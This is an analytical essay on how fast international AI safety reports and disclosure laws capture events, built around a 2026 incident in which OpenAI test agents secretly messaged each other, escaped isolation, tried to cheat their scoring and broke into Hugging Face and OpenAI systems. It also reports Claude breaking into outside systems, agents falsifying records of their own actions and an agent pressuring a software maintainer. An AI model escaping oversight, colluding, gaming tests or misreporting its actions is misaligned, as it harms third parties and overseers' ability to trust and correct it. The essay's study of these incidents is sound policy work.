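When the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its Preliminary Report in July, the United Nations promised regular assessments and thematic briefs "as AI evolves". The panel's only brief so far is *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, published on 21 September 2026. It examines an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

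OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. It had turned off some of its usual safeguards and believed it had isolated the models from the internet and each other. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents stuck on them found a way to exchange messages, got onto the internet and looked for ways to cheat the test. They broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, and other agents later broke into parts of OpenAI's. No human directed the individual steps. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

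The dates come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI released with it.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 12 May |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents | 0 |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access | About 14 |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads staff to the messages, and they let the test continue | 46 |
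| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal service | 54 |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | 56 |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 60–62 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion | 65 |
| 19 July | An alert prompts the investigation that uncovers the whole incident | 68 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents were responsible | 70 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish full accounts | 106 |
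| 21 September | The UN panel publishes its brief | 132 |

These dates fit the panel's description of the agents as active between May and July. The starting point is slightly arbitrary, because OpenAI's technical report begins on 8 May, when an agent tried and failed to reach the internet. Counting from then would add four days. Independent researchers have also found traces of OpenAI agents on a German programming wiki in May and June, according to *'Warning shots' for AI*, a page by the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours.

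More than half of the 132 days passed before OpenAI disclosed anything, mainly because the people who saw the early signs did not understand them or did not pass them on. Staff investigating the alert of 27 June worked out that agents were using an internal service to exchange messages, but OpenAI writes that the leaders handling the outage a week later did not know about the messages or understand what they meant. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response. Little of the delay was due to secrecy, since OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, the day it connected its agents to the attack, and told the public the next day.

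The total gap therefore also includes the time a developer needs to find out what its own models are doing, which the stages measured so far leave out. Published studies would not have helped here either. The model behind most of the attack was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so no outsider could have bought access and tested it. Governments know about the model only because it caused an incident.

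Of the remaining 62 days, the investigations took 36 and the brief took 26. By the time the panel published, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and was using a stronger model internally. At the recent pace of progress, the frontier advances about five ECI points in 132 days.

### What the panel gave up for speed

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released the text as an "advance unedited version" during the General Assembly's High-Level Week. It said it would post updated versions at the same link, but its page still lists the 21 September version as current.

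A bigger drawback is that the brief rests on a single case. One incident can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens or whether other developers' models would behave the same way. The panel draws on wider research to make up for this, and acknowledges that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. Comparing all 44 would have given governments a much better idea of how common the problem is, but it would have taken longer than 26 days.

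The panel also had to rely heavily on OpenAI. Its main sources were the two companies' disclosures and the investigation by Wijk and Cotra of METR, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked Wijk and colleagues to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, seven of the 69 days from the first message to OpenAI's discovery. Wijk and colleagues give the official scope as 26 June to 13 July, but virtually everything they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The panel had no independent account of the May messages, the missed warnings or the break-in at OpenAI itself to compare with the company's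 version.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, apart from a high-level description of the scope and terms. It limited the investigators to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They also acknowledge that developers might not invite outsiders in again if the report were too harsh. They write that this concern affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

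Even so, this investigation gave the panel a second explanation of why the agents attacked Hugging Face, published the same day as OpenAI's. OpenAI writes that a primary driver was agents looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked. The accounts overlap, because OpenAI also describes agents worrying about the scoring, but a panel trying to explain what the agents were pursuing needs both.

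Waiting for the full accounts was probably also wise because the first reports of an incident are often wrong. On 29 July, Fortune (2026) reported a correction to one of them, clarifying that the agents had exploited an insecure program belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and had not compromised Modal's own infrastructure. A brief written in the first week might have wrongly blamed Modal.

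### Misaligned agents or a careless company?

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) published *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, a critique of the brief, 15 days after the brief came out. They ask why the panel picked this incident for its first brief and why it treated the incident as a problem of AI agents at all. It looks to them like a familiar failure of secure design, oversight and corporate conduct that happened to involve agents. They argue that presenting it as a new kind of risk makes people look for technical answers and forget to ask who built the system and what incentives its builders had to secure it.

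OpenAI's timeline largely supports them. Staff let the test continue after one alert, and the company resumed testing two days after discovering that agents had taken control of an internal service. The panel concedes part of the point in its press release, which calls neglect of basic cybersecurity the "default interpretation and immediate lesson" of the incident.

But weak security explains only how the agents got out, and the panel is also interested in what they did next. Wijk and colleagues found agents that recognised the attack as outside their task and joined in anyway. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents successfully falsified parts of the record of their own actions, though only on a small scale. Better isolation would have prevented the damage but not removed the agents' tendency to behave this way, which matters more as models get better at finding ways out.

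Tucker and colleagues also object to the brief's framing. They argue that the system did exactly what OpenAI built it to do, because harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a developer gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and barely enforces any rules. OpenAI's account partly supports this, since the company found that training had reinforced complex cheating in a run that contributed to the model. However, the panel uses "misalignment" to mean something very similar, that training has produced goals that conflict with what people intended. The two sides mostly agree about the cause, and they mainly disagree about whether to respond with better training methods or by holding the company liable.

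Tucker and colleagues' complaint about the brief's language is harder to dismiss. The panel explains in the brief that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, which follows from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". This fairly answers the charge that the brief hides OpenAI's responsibility. But Tucker and colleagues also quote a passage in which agents "willingly took the risk" of losing their reward for the benefit of the group, which is hard to read as shorthand for anything observable.

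The critics want more attention to liability as a remedy. The brief does describe it as an established way to make those responsible for unsafe activity bear some of the costs, and it considers how insurers could encourage caution. It also lists difficulties, such as proving what caused the harm and dealing with losses too large for one firm to pay. The panel could hardly have gone much further, because the General Assembly allows it to describe options but not to recommend any. It therefore reviews what aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity do and leaves the choice to governments.

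Tucker and colleagues also think the panel uses a disputed story about catastrophe to justify concern, when corporate misconduct would be reason enough to act. The panel answers that it gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and states that no reliable estimate exists. This is accurate, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks the brief should not have covered the subject. Lastly, they object that the panel itself is opaque. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported on its ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

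### Which delays a short report can remove

The brief shortened the gap mainly because it did not have to wait for an annual report. It came out 26 days after the full accounts of 26 August. Without it, the panel would probably have first covered the incident in its May 2027 report, about seven months later. A Key Update in autumn 2026 could have shortened the Safety Report's delay in the same way.

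An annual report can be just as fast if the evidence is published at the right time. The panel's Preliminary Report covered the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview 127 days after Anthropic's staff began using the model, five days fewer than the brief took to cover the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic published its findings in April, in time for a report due in July. If it had published them in August, governments might have waited until the following May. Short reports don't depend on this timing, provided somebody decides to write one.

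Short reports do much less to reduce the drafting lag. That lag was at most 26 days for the brief and 30 for the Preliminary Report, and both bodies would probably have to give up still more review to go faster. Short reports also cannot reduce the study lag, although their writers can choose a subject on which evidence already exists. The format suits an incident with a finished investigation but not gradual effects on jobs or education, so a body that published mainly briefs would tend to favour sudden, well-documented events at companies that disclose them.

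Short reports also cannot shorten the time before disclosure. Even if the panel had written its brief overnight on 26 August, 106 of the 132 days would have remained. Some governments did not wait for the brief. According to 80,000 Hours, 30 Democrats in the US House of Representatives sent OpenAI 23 questions about the incident on 10 August, six weeks before the brief. The brief was more useful to countries that have no frontier developer to question, and to diplomats who needed one account they could all refer to.

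The panel could have started on 5 August, when, according to Fortune, OpenAI described the agents' secret message board in a conference talk. If it had taken the same 26 days, it would have published on 31 August, three weeks sooner. But the outside investigators did not publish until 26 August, so the panel would have had to write most of the brief from OpenAI's account alone. Three weeks is a small gain for relying so heavily on that account, because the brief's readers include governments that already distrust American companies.

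## What developers disclose and what government testers see early

A government can learn about a capability before any academic has studied it if the developer reports it or if government staff test the model. Either route could shorten the total gap by months. But the two international reports can cite only published evidence, and much of what developers and testers tell governments stays confidential.

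### What companies publish by choice

Developers usually publish a system card on release day, but some cards come weeks later. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published the model card 22 days later. That summer, xAI took 42 days to publish one for Grok 4. In both cases, people were using a frontier model before its developer had published any safety results for it.

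Some developers also publish risk reports, which assess the dangers from their models as a group, including models they use only in-house. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that Claude produced a "large majority" of the code merged into its production software. The company also said AI had made its research significantly faster, though probably not twice as fast.

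A month later, Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the figure on 17 September, 17 days after the end of August. No international report has been that quick. But Anthropic released the February figure in the same post, 201 days after the end of February, and readers need both figures to see how fast the share was growing.

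The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations check figures like this one, with about the same access as its internal risk staff. The post also covers how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power between uses.

Anthropic had been slower to disclose earlier results. In June 2026 it described an experiment in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The November result was at least six months old when the public saw it, and the April result was at least one month old.

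No rule requires Anthropic to keep publishing these figures or its rivals to publish comparable ones, so a developer can stop publishing a measurement as soon as it becomes embarrassing. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation to make US companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models.

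### Incidents come out months later

Companies were much slower to disclose what their models had done wrong. Most sources give only the month of an incident, so the delays below are ranges.

| Event in 2026 | Who learned of it, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Claude breaks into outside systems during tests, first in April | The public, 30 July | 91 to 120 days for the earliest case |
| A Claude test model submits a US visa application in May | US State Department, 8 October | 130 to 160 days |
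| The same model submits 19 more in August | US State Department, 8 October | 38 to 68 days |
| An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal in June | Australian government, September | 63 to 121 days |
| Agents misbehave in the UK AI Security Institute's tests in July | The public, 4 August | 4 to 34 days |

The first row comes from *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude had got into the live systems of three organisations. In one run, Claude uploaded a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 computers belonging to people unconnected with the test.

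Most of that delay apparently passed before Anthropic looked for the cases, which it published nine days after OpenAI's disclosure gave it a reason to search. A legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have shortened the delay very little, but better monitoring might have shortened it by three months.

The visa applications went through a public form on the State Department's website. Aydogan (2026) reported in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that officials processed none of them and that the model had not compromised any agency's systems. Anthropic published an account a day after telling the department but did not name the systems involved. The American public learned from an official that the visa form was one of them.

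The Medicare case was more serious. Information Age (2026) reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Australia is rich, has its own AI specialists and has close ties to Washington, yet it waited at least two months to hear that an American company's agent had entered a government portal. A poorer country with weaker monitoring might not hear about such an incident at all.

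*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026) reports that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Some had been published earlier, so the delays vary. A May or June case first published on 16 October would have been 108 to 168 days old.

The cases are also hard to compare. IST notes that the disclosures varied in detail, and asks what a standard form should look like. It wants the exact test instructions, for example, because without them a reader can't separate a model's own tendencies from the effects of a badly written prompt. Anyone assessing how common such behaviour is would need the same facts about every case, along with the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. Anthropic gave its total, and six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Most of those runs probably gave Claude no route to the internet,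 so the rate among runs where a break-in was possible must be higher.

### What outsiders got wrong about training compute

Outsiders fill the gaps in disclosure with estimates, and in December 2026 Anthropic revealed that one important set had been wrong. Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, has long served as a rough guide to how capable and potentially dangerous the model is. Companies rarely publish it, so researchers estimate it from chips, prices and speed.

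Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of the computation used to train the company's models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic clarified that this total includes the later stages of training as well as the first, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026).

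An earlier hint came in March 2025, when Willison (2025) posted a correction from another writer. Anthropic had contacted that writer after publication to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The company did not make a general statement until 21 months later, which was about 11 months late for a model released in January 2026.

The error matters because people used the estimates to predict progress. If better models needed ever larger training runs, observers could predict the next advance by counting chips. In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, argues that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms, and that progress could speed up without much larger runs as AI takes on more of the research. An international report that judged the pace of progress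 mainly from compute could therefore miss an acceleration.

Anthropic gave no figure for any particular model, and the word "most" in its statement may exclude the models that governments care about most. Vladimir Nesov points out in a comment on the LessWrong post that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 operations without contradicting the statement.

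Kaplan's post also gave outsiders rare evidence about models they cannot use. It charts pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the charts include three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026, and that the November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2 on general capability. OpenAI had published a similar chart on 22 November that included one unreleased model from that month.

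These charts show the public within weeks that a stronger model exists, but they show much less about risk. As Kaplan explains, pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A model could become much better at hacking during that stage without moving on the loss chart. The August model had also existed for at least three months before its dot appeared.

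### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with revenue over $500 million in the previous year.

Such a developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarizing its risk assessments and any part outside evaluators played. This makes part of the traditional system card compulsory. Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

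Unusually, the act also covers risks from a developer's internal use of its models. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, every three months unless it chooses another reasonable schedule. State officials could therefore learn about an internal model's dangers before its release, but the public could not, because the act exempts these summaries from the state's public records law.

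Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, counting from its discovery, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. It covers:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights, if this leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
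- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

Neither a visa application that nobody processed nor a breach with minor effects seems to fit any of these. The law was written with disasters in mind, but most of the useful evidence in 2026 came from near misses.

The compute threshold narrows the act's scope further. If most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, they are not "frontier models" under SB 53. Anthropic can then release them without the compulsory report and does not have to tell the state about incidents involving them. It publishes system cards for its models anyway, but the law was supposed to stop disclosure from depending on developers' goodwill.

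According to IT之家, McCandlish said the Hugging Face incident fell outside the rules because they rely on this threshold. His claim is hard to verify because the main models involved were OpenAI's, and he also said Anthropic cannot see other developers' training figures. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported the bill, but since June it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

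From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymised and combined. An incident that a company reported in January 2026 could therefore take a year to reach the public, and the report would not name the model or the company.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and legislators then amended it to follow California's law closely. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, too late to produce disclosures for either international report of 2026.

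New York's law uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's, and also requires a published safety framework and a report at release. The main difference is that New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California gives them about two weeks. New York's reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can also issue its own annual reports on frontier developers.

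Both states' deadlines start only after the company notices an incident or has grounds to believe one happened. For the break-ins that Anthropic found in July, a 72-hour deadline would have shortened the lag of three or four months by at most a few days.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU set its threshold ten times lower. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Since a developer plans how much computing it will use before a large training run, the Commission could know months before release that a model is coming, but not what it will be able to do.

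The act also requires providers of these models to test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detailed rules for companies that sign it. Before putting a model on the EU market, a signatory sends the AI Office a report on the model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. Under some conditions, it can delay the full report by up to 15 business days.

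The code gives signatories two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths and 15 for other serious harms. These periods start when the company learns that its model was involved. If a breach like the Medicare one had happened in Europe, it might well have fallen under the five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that haven't signed must still obey the act and show in some other way that they do. The Commission gained the power to fine providers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

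The act is weakest on internal models because its duties concern models that a provider places on the European market. Its preamble excludes a developer's own model used purely for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A separate exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during testing, and some involved models that had no release date, so whether the law covers them depends on how broadly these exemptions are read. A test that breaks into someone else's computers affects the outside world, which is a good argument against reading them too broadly.

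The public sees little of what the AI Office receives. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and officials must protect trade secrets.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Report on a new model | At release | At release | Before EU release, with limited extensions |
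| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days for signatories |
| Recipient of incident reports | California's Office of Emergency Services | New York's Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Internal models | Covered, through regular summaries | Covered on similar lines | Partly, mainly before a planned release |
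| What the public sees | Framework and release report; incidents only as yearly totals | Framework and release report | Summaries, where necessary |

In October, a White House task force told AI companies to report and fix security incidents involving their models. Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that Anthropic's visa applications had prompted the order, and called the order a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over developers. The task force described reporting as a national security obligation, but according to Aydogan its statement named no penalties for companies that ignore the order. If the order works, the US government will learn about incidents sooner, but nothing in it helps the Australian government.

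### What Chinese developers and rules disclose

China regulates AI services more tightly than the United States does, but mostly for other purposes. Under its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company offering the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes lists of services that have passed, but not the assessments, which mostly cover whether the service produces forbidden content.

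The measures exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so they give the authorities no routine view of internal models. Since November 2025, China's general cybersecurity rules have given operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious incident and most other network operators four hours. These reports also go to officials and not to the public.

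Chinese companies disclose some things that American ones keep secret. When DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, it stated in the technical report that the final training had taken 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. Outsiders could calculate the compute that same day, whereas Anthropic waited until December 2026 to give even an upper limit for most of its models. DeepSeek also let anyone download V3, so researchers could test it without asking permission.

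Anthropic and OpenAI, however, tend to disclose more than DeepSeek about dangerous capabilities. The V3 report has plenty of benchmark scores but nothing comparable to the sections on biological weapons and hacking in an Anthropic or OpenAI system card. DeepSeek did publish safety tests of its next major model, R1, in a peer-reviewed *Nature* article in September 2025, 240 days after the model became available.

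*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, December 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses its training data, its computing power and how people use its models.

| Company | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| DeepSeek | 32 |
| Meta | 31 |
| Alibaba | 26 |
| xAI | 14 |

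The 13 companies averaged 41, compared with 58 in the 2024 edition. Some of that fall is due to changes in the indicators and the set of companies. A company's nationality explains little of the variation in scores, since DeepSeek is only three points behind OpenAI and well ahead of xAI. IBM, by far the most open company, does not make frontier models. For the companies that do, more than half of the information covered by the index was missing.

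The index is also limited as a measure of delay, because a developer earns the same point whether it discloses a fact on release day or six months later. Adding the date of each disclosure would make the index far more useful for working out how old the public's knowledge is.

### What government testers see

Government testers can study a model before its developer publishes a report on it. Britain founded its institute in 2023, and leading developers have since let it test models before release. Stan (2026) points out in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that they do so voluntarily. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release.

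The two institutes published a joint report on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024, 28 days after Anthropic released the model, and another on OpenAI's o1 on 18 December, 13 days after its release. They tested both models' skills in biology, hacking and software development. For the Claude model, they also tried to get past the safeguards and mostly succeeded.

Those delays are short. The o1 report gave officials results from testers with no product to sell, six weeks sooner than a typical preprint would have. If the institutes had published this quickly for every major model, the study lag for some of the most important risks would have fallen to two to four weeks.

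Government testers' findings on new models often appear only as a few paragraphs in the developer's system card, if at all. In December 2025 the British institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of testing more than 30 models. The report is valuable for showing how quickly models have improved in areas such as hacking and biology. But it doesn't name the models behind most of its results, so readers can't check a result against other tests of the same model or tell whether the model is still on sale.

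CAISI was much more specific about Chinese models. On 30 September 2025 it published an evaluation that named three DeepSeek models and compared them with American ones. The newest, V3.1, had been out for 40 days, and the updated version of R1 for 125. CAISI needed no agreement with DeepSeek because anyone can download the models. The result is slightly perverse, since releasing models openly exposes a developer to a detailed and critical report by a rival government, while those that grant private access can usually expect discretion.

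Testers publish most fully when something goes wrong in their own tests. On 4 August 2026, the British institute described 17 actions that agents had taken without permission during its hacking tests in July. Claude Mythos 5 took 15 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. IST judged the institute's account the most thorough of the summer's disclosures.

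The institute then used its access to replay the scenario, which outsiders could not have done with public information. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), published in October, found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make an attack less likely. The basic facts were therefore public within about a month, and a partial explanation within about three. An academic team would have struggled to match that, especially because the institute had run the tests with the developers' hacking safeguards turned off.

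### Washington's request to keep models from the British institute

Government testers can easily lose this access. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until the United States had reviewed them, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), which cited Politico. The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

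According to Stan, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute, saying that only a set of US organisations had access and that the company was working with the government to widen it. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

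The White House reasonably worried that a model that can find unknown flaws in common software would be dangerous to share before defenders had time to fix them, and that each additional recipient might leak it. But a senior official also told Politico that the policy applied because "they're American companies", which suggests that Washington wanted to control access as well as protect its computers.

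On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's story, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request. Developers could again give the institute early access without getting into trouble with the administration, according to the Reuters account carried by The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately answered Reuters' questions, so the evidence for the reversal, unlike that for the original request, comes from a single newspaper's report.

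The reversal allowed sharing again but did not require it. *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen* (Linford, 2026) describes it as one of a series of American decisions since June about who could use or test frontier models, including an earlier refusal to exempt British nationals from restrictions on Claude Fable 5. Linford also reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was about to argue that the country could not rely on the companies alone. Britain can do little about this alone because it has no frontier developer of its own to compel. If the United States can cut off a close ally that has one of the best testing teams in the world, other countries have little reason to expect access.

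### How much of this reaches the international reports

Developers' own publications reach the reports easily, and the industry supplied a third of the works sampled from the 2026 Safety Report. Most other evidence from developers and government testers stays out because it is confidential. The Safety Report's secretariat works inside the British institute, but the report's writers cannot use unpublished results from colleagues there. Similarly, a government nominee commenting on a draft may know from a confidential test that a sentence is wrong. The nominee can object to the sentence but cannot give the writers a source for a better one.

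Even published results can come out too late for an assessment to use. The British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of government testing, came out on 18 December 2025, 18 days after the evidence cut-off for the 2026 Safety Report. The two sides could have avoided this by comparing their schedules, which required no new powers.

A subtler problem is that developers influence the evidence that reports do include. A developer decides which measurements to publish, which version of a model to give testers and how long they have with it. Anthropic published its figure for Claude's share of its research because it wanted people to know how fast that share was growing, at a time when it was calling for slower development. The figure may well be accurate, but an international report that cites it without comparable figures from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers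 would base its description of the industry on the company that says the most publicly.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls the institutions that could provide independent assessments "embryonic". The new laws may help these institutions less than supporters hope, because the laws mainly move information from companies to regulators. California's first summary of incidents is not due until 2027. The UN panel might be able to use it in the report it plans for May, but the summary will contain only totals without names, which can show whether incidents are becoming more common but not why.

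Officials could publish more without revealing secrets. A regulator could state how many internal models companies have reported and how long those models have been in use. A testing institute could publish a short, dated result for every model it tests, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Both disclosures would provide independent evidence for international risk assessments within weeks.

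For now, whether a disclosure comes out in time for a Safety Report is largely a matter of luck. Kaplan published his statement on training compute on 4 December 2026. If the next report takes evidence until the end of November, as the last one did, it will miss the statement by four days, and a government that relies on the full editions may not read about it until early 2028.

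## What states can and cannot rely on the reports for

Whether an old report is good enough depends on what a government wants it for. A year-old report will serve a diplomat who needs a definition of "loss of control" almost as well as a new one, but it will probably mislead a negotiator who wants to know what a rival's best model can do this month. The ages in the table are rough judgements, except the last, which is calculated below.

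| Use | How old the evidence may be | What a government must know | Do the reports supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on terms and an agenda for talks | One to two years | Kinds of risk, how they arise, where experts disagree | Mostly |
| Writing domestic rules on testing and reporting | About a year for a rule's design, a few months for any number in it | Which tests work, what incidents look like, which rules have worked elsewhere | Partly |
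| Judging a rival's capability or its compliance with a limit | Six to ten weeks | What the rival's developers have in-house and what they do with it | No |

### Terms and an agenda for talks

The events of 2026 were a fair test of the first use. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) records a February session on the Safety Report where the moderator asked Bengio what had changed most since 2025. He named the growing autonomy of AI agents, which would work for hours or days with credentials, internet access and less human oversight. He added that agents had begun to interact with each other and that the early signs were "a bit concerning". Five months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face together. A government that had planned its talks around Bengio's answer would have discussed the right subject, even though the report's figures on agents were out of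 date by then.

Governments still lack shared definitions. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that on 23 September Bengio asked the UN Security Council for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way of reporting one. Three days later, the United States and China announced a channel for handling "AI-related incidents", according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in mid-November it was still unclear how serious an incident had to be to require an alert, who would staff the channel and what would happen after a warning.

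The two governments may not use the same name for the technology. The Trump administration prefers "superintelligence", while the Safety Report uses "general-purpose AI". Agreeing on definitions requires a lot of debate but few recent test results, so a yearly report is well suited to it. The UN panel could propose a definition of an incident in May 2027, and the definition would still be useful a year later.

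### Rules on testing and reporting

The evidence behind a law keeps ageing while the law is passed and comes into force. New York's RAISE Act takes effect about a year after the governor signed it. If a legislature moving at that speed relied on a Safety Report whose newest evidence was eight months old, the average for the 2025 edition, that evidence would be at least 20 months old when the law took effect. At the recent pace, the best models would have gained about 23 ECI points in the meantime.

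A rule can remain useful despite this lag if it doesn't depend on a fixed number. According to both reports, models can recognise tests and developers largely test their own products, so a law should probably require outside testers and continued monitoring after release. Nothing that happened in 2026 has weakened either conclusion. The threshold of 10^26 operations in the American state laws has held up much worse, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it.

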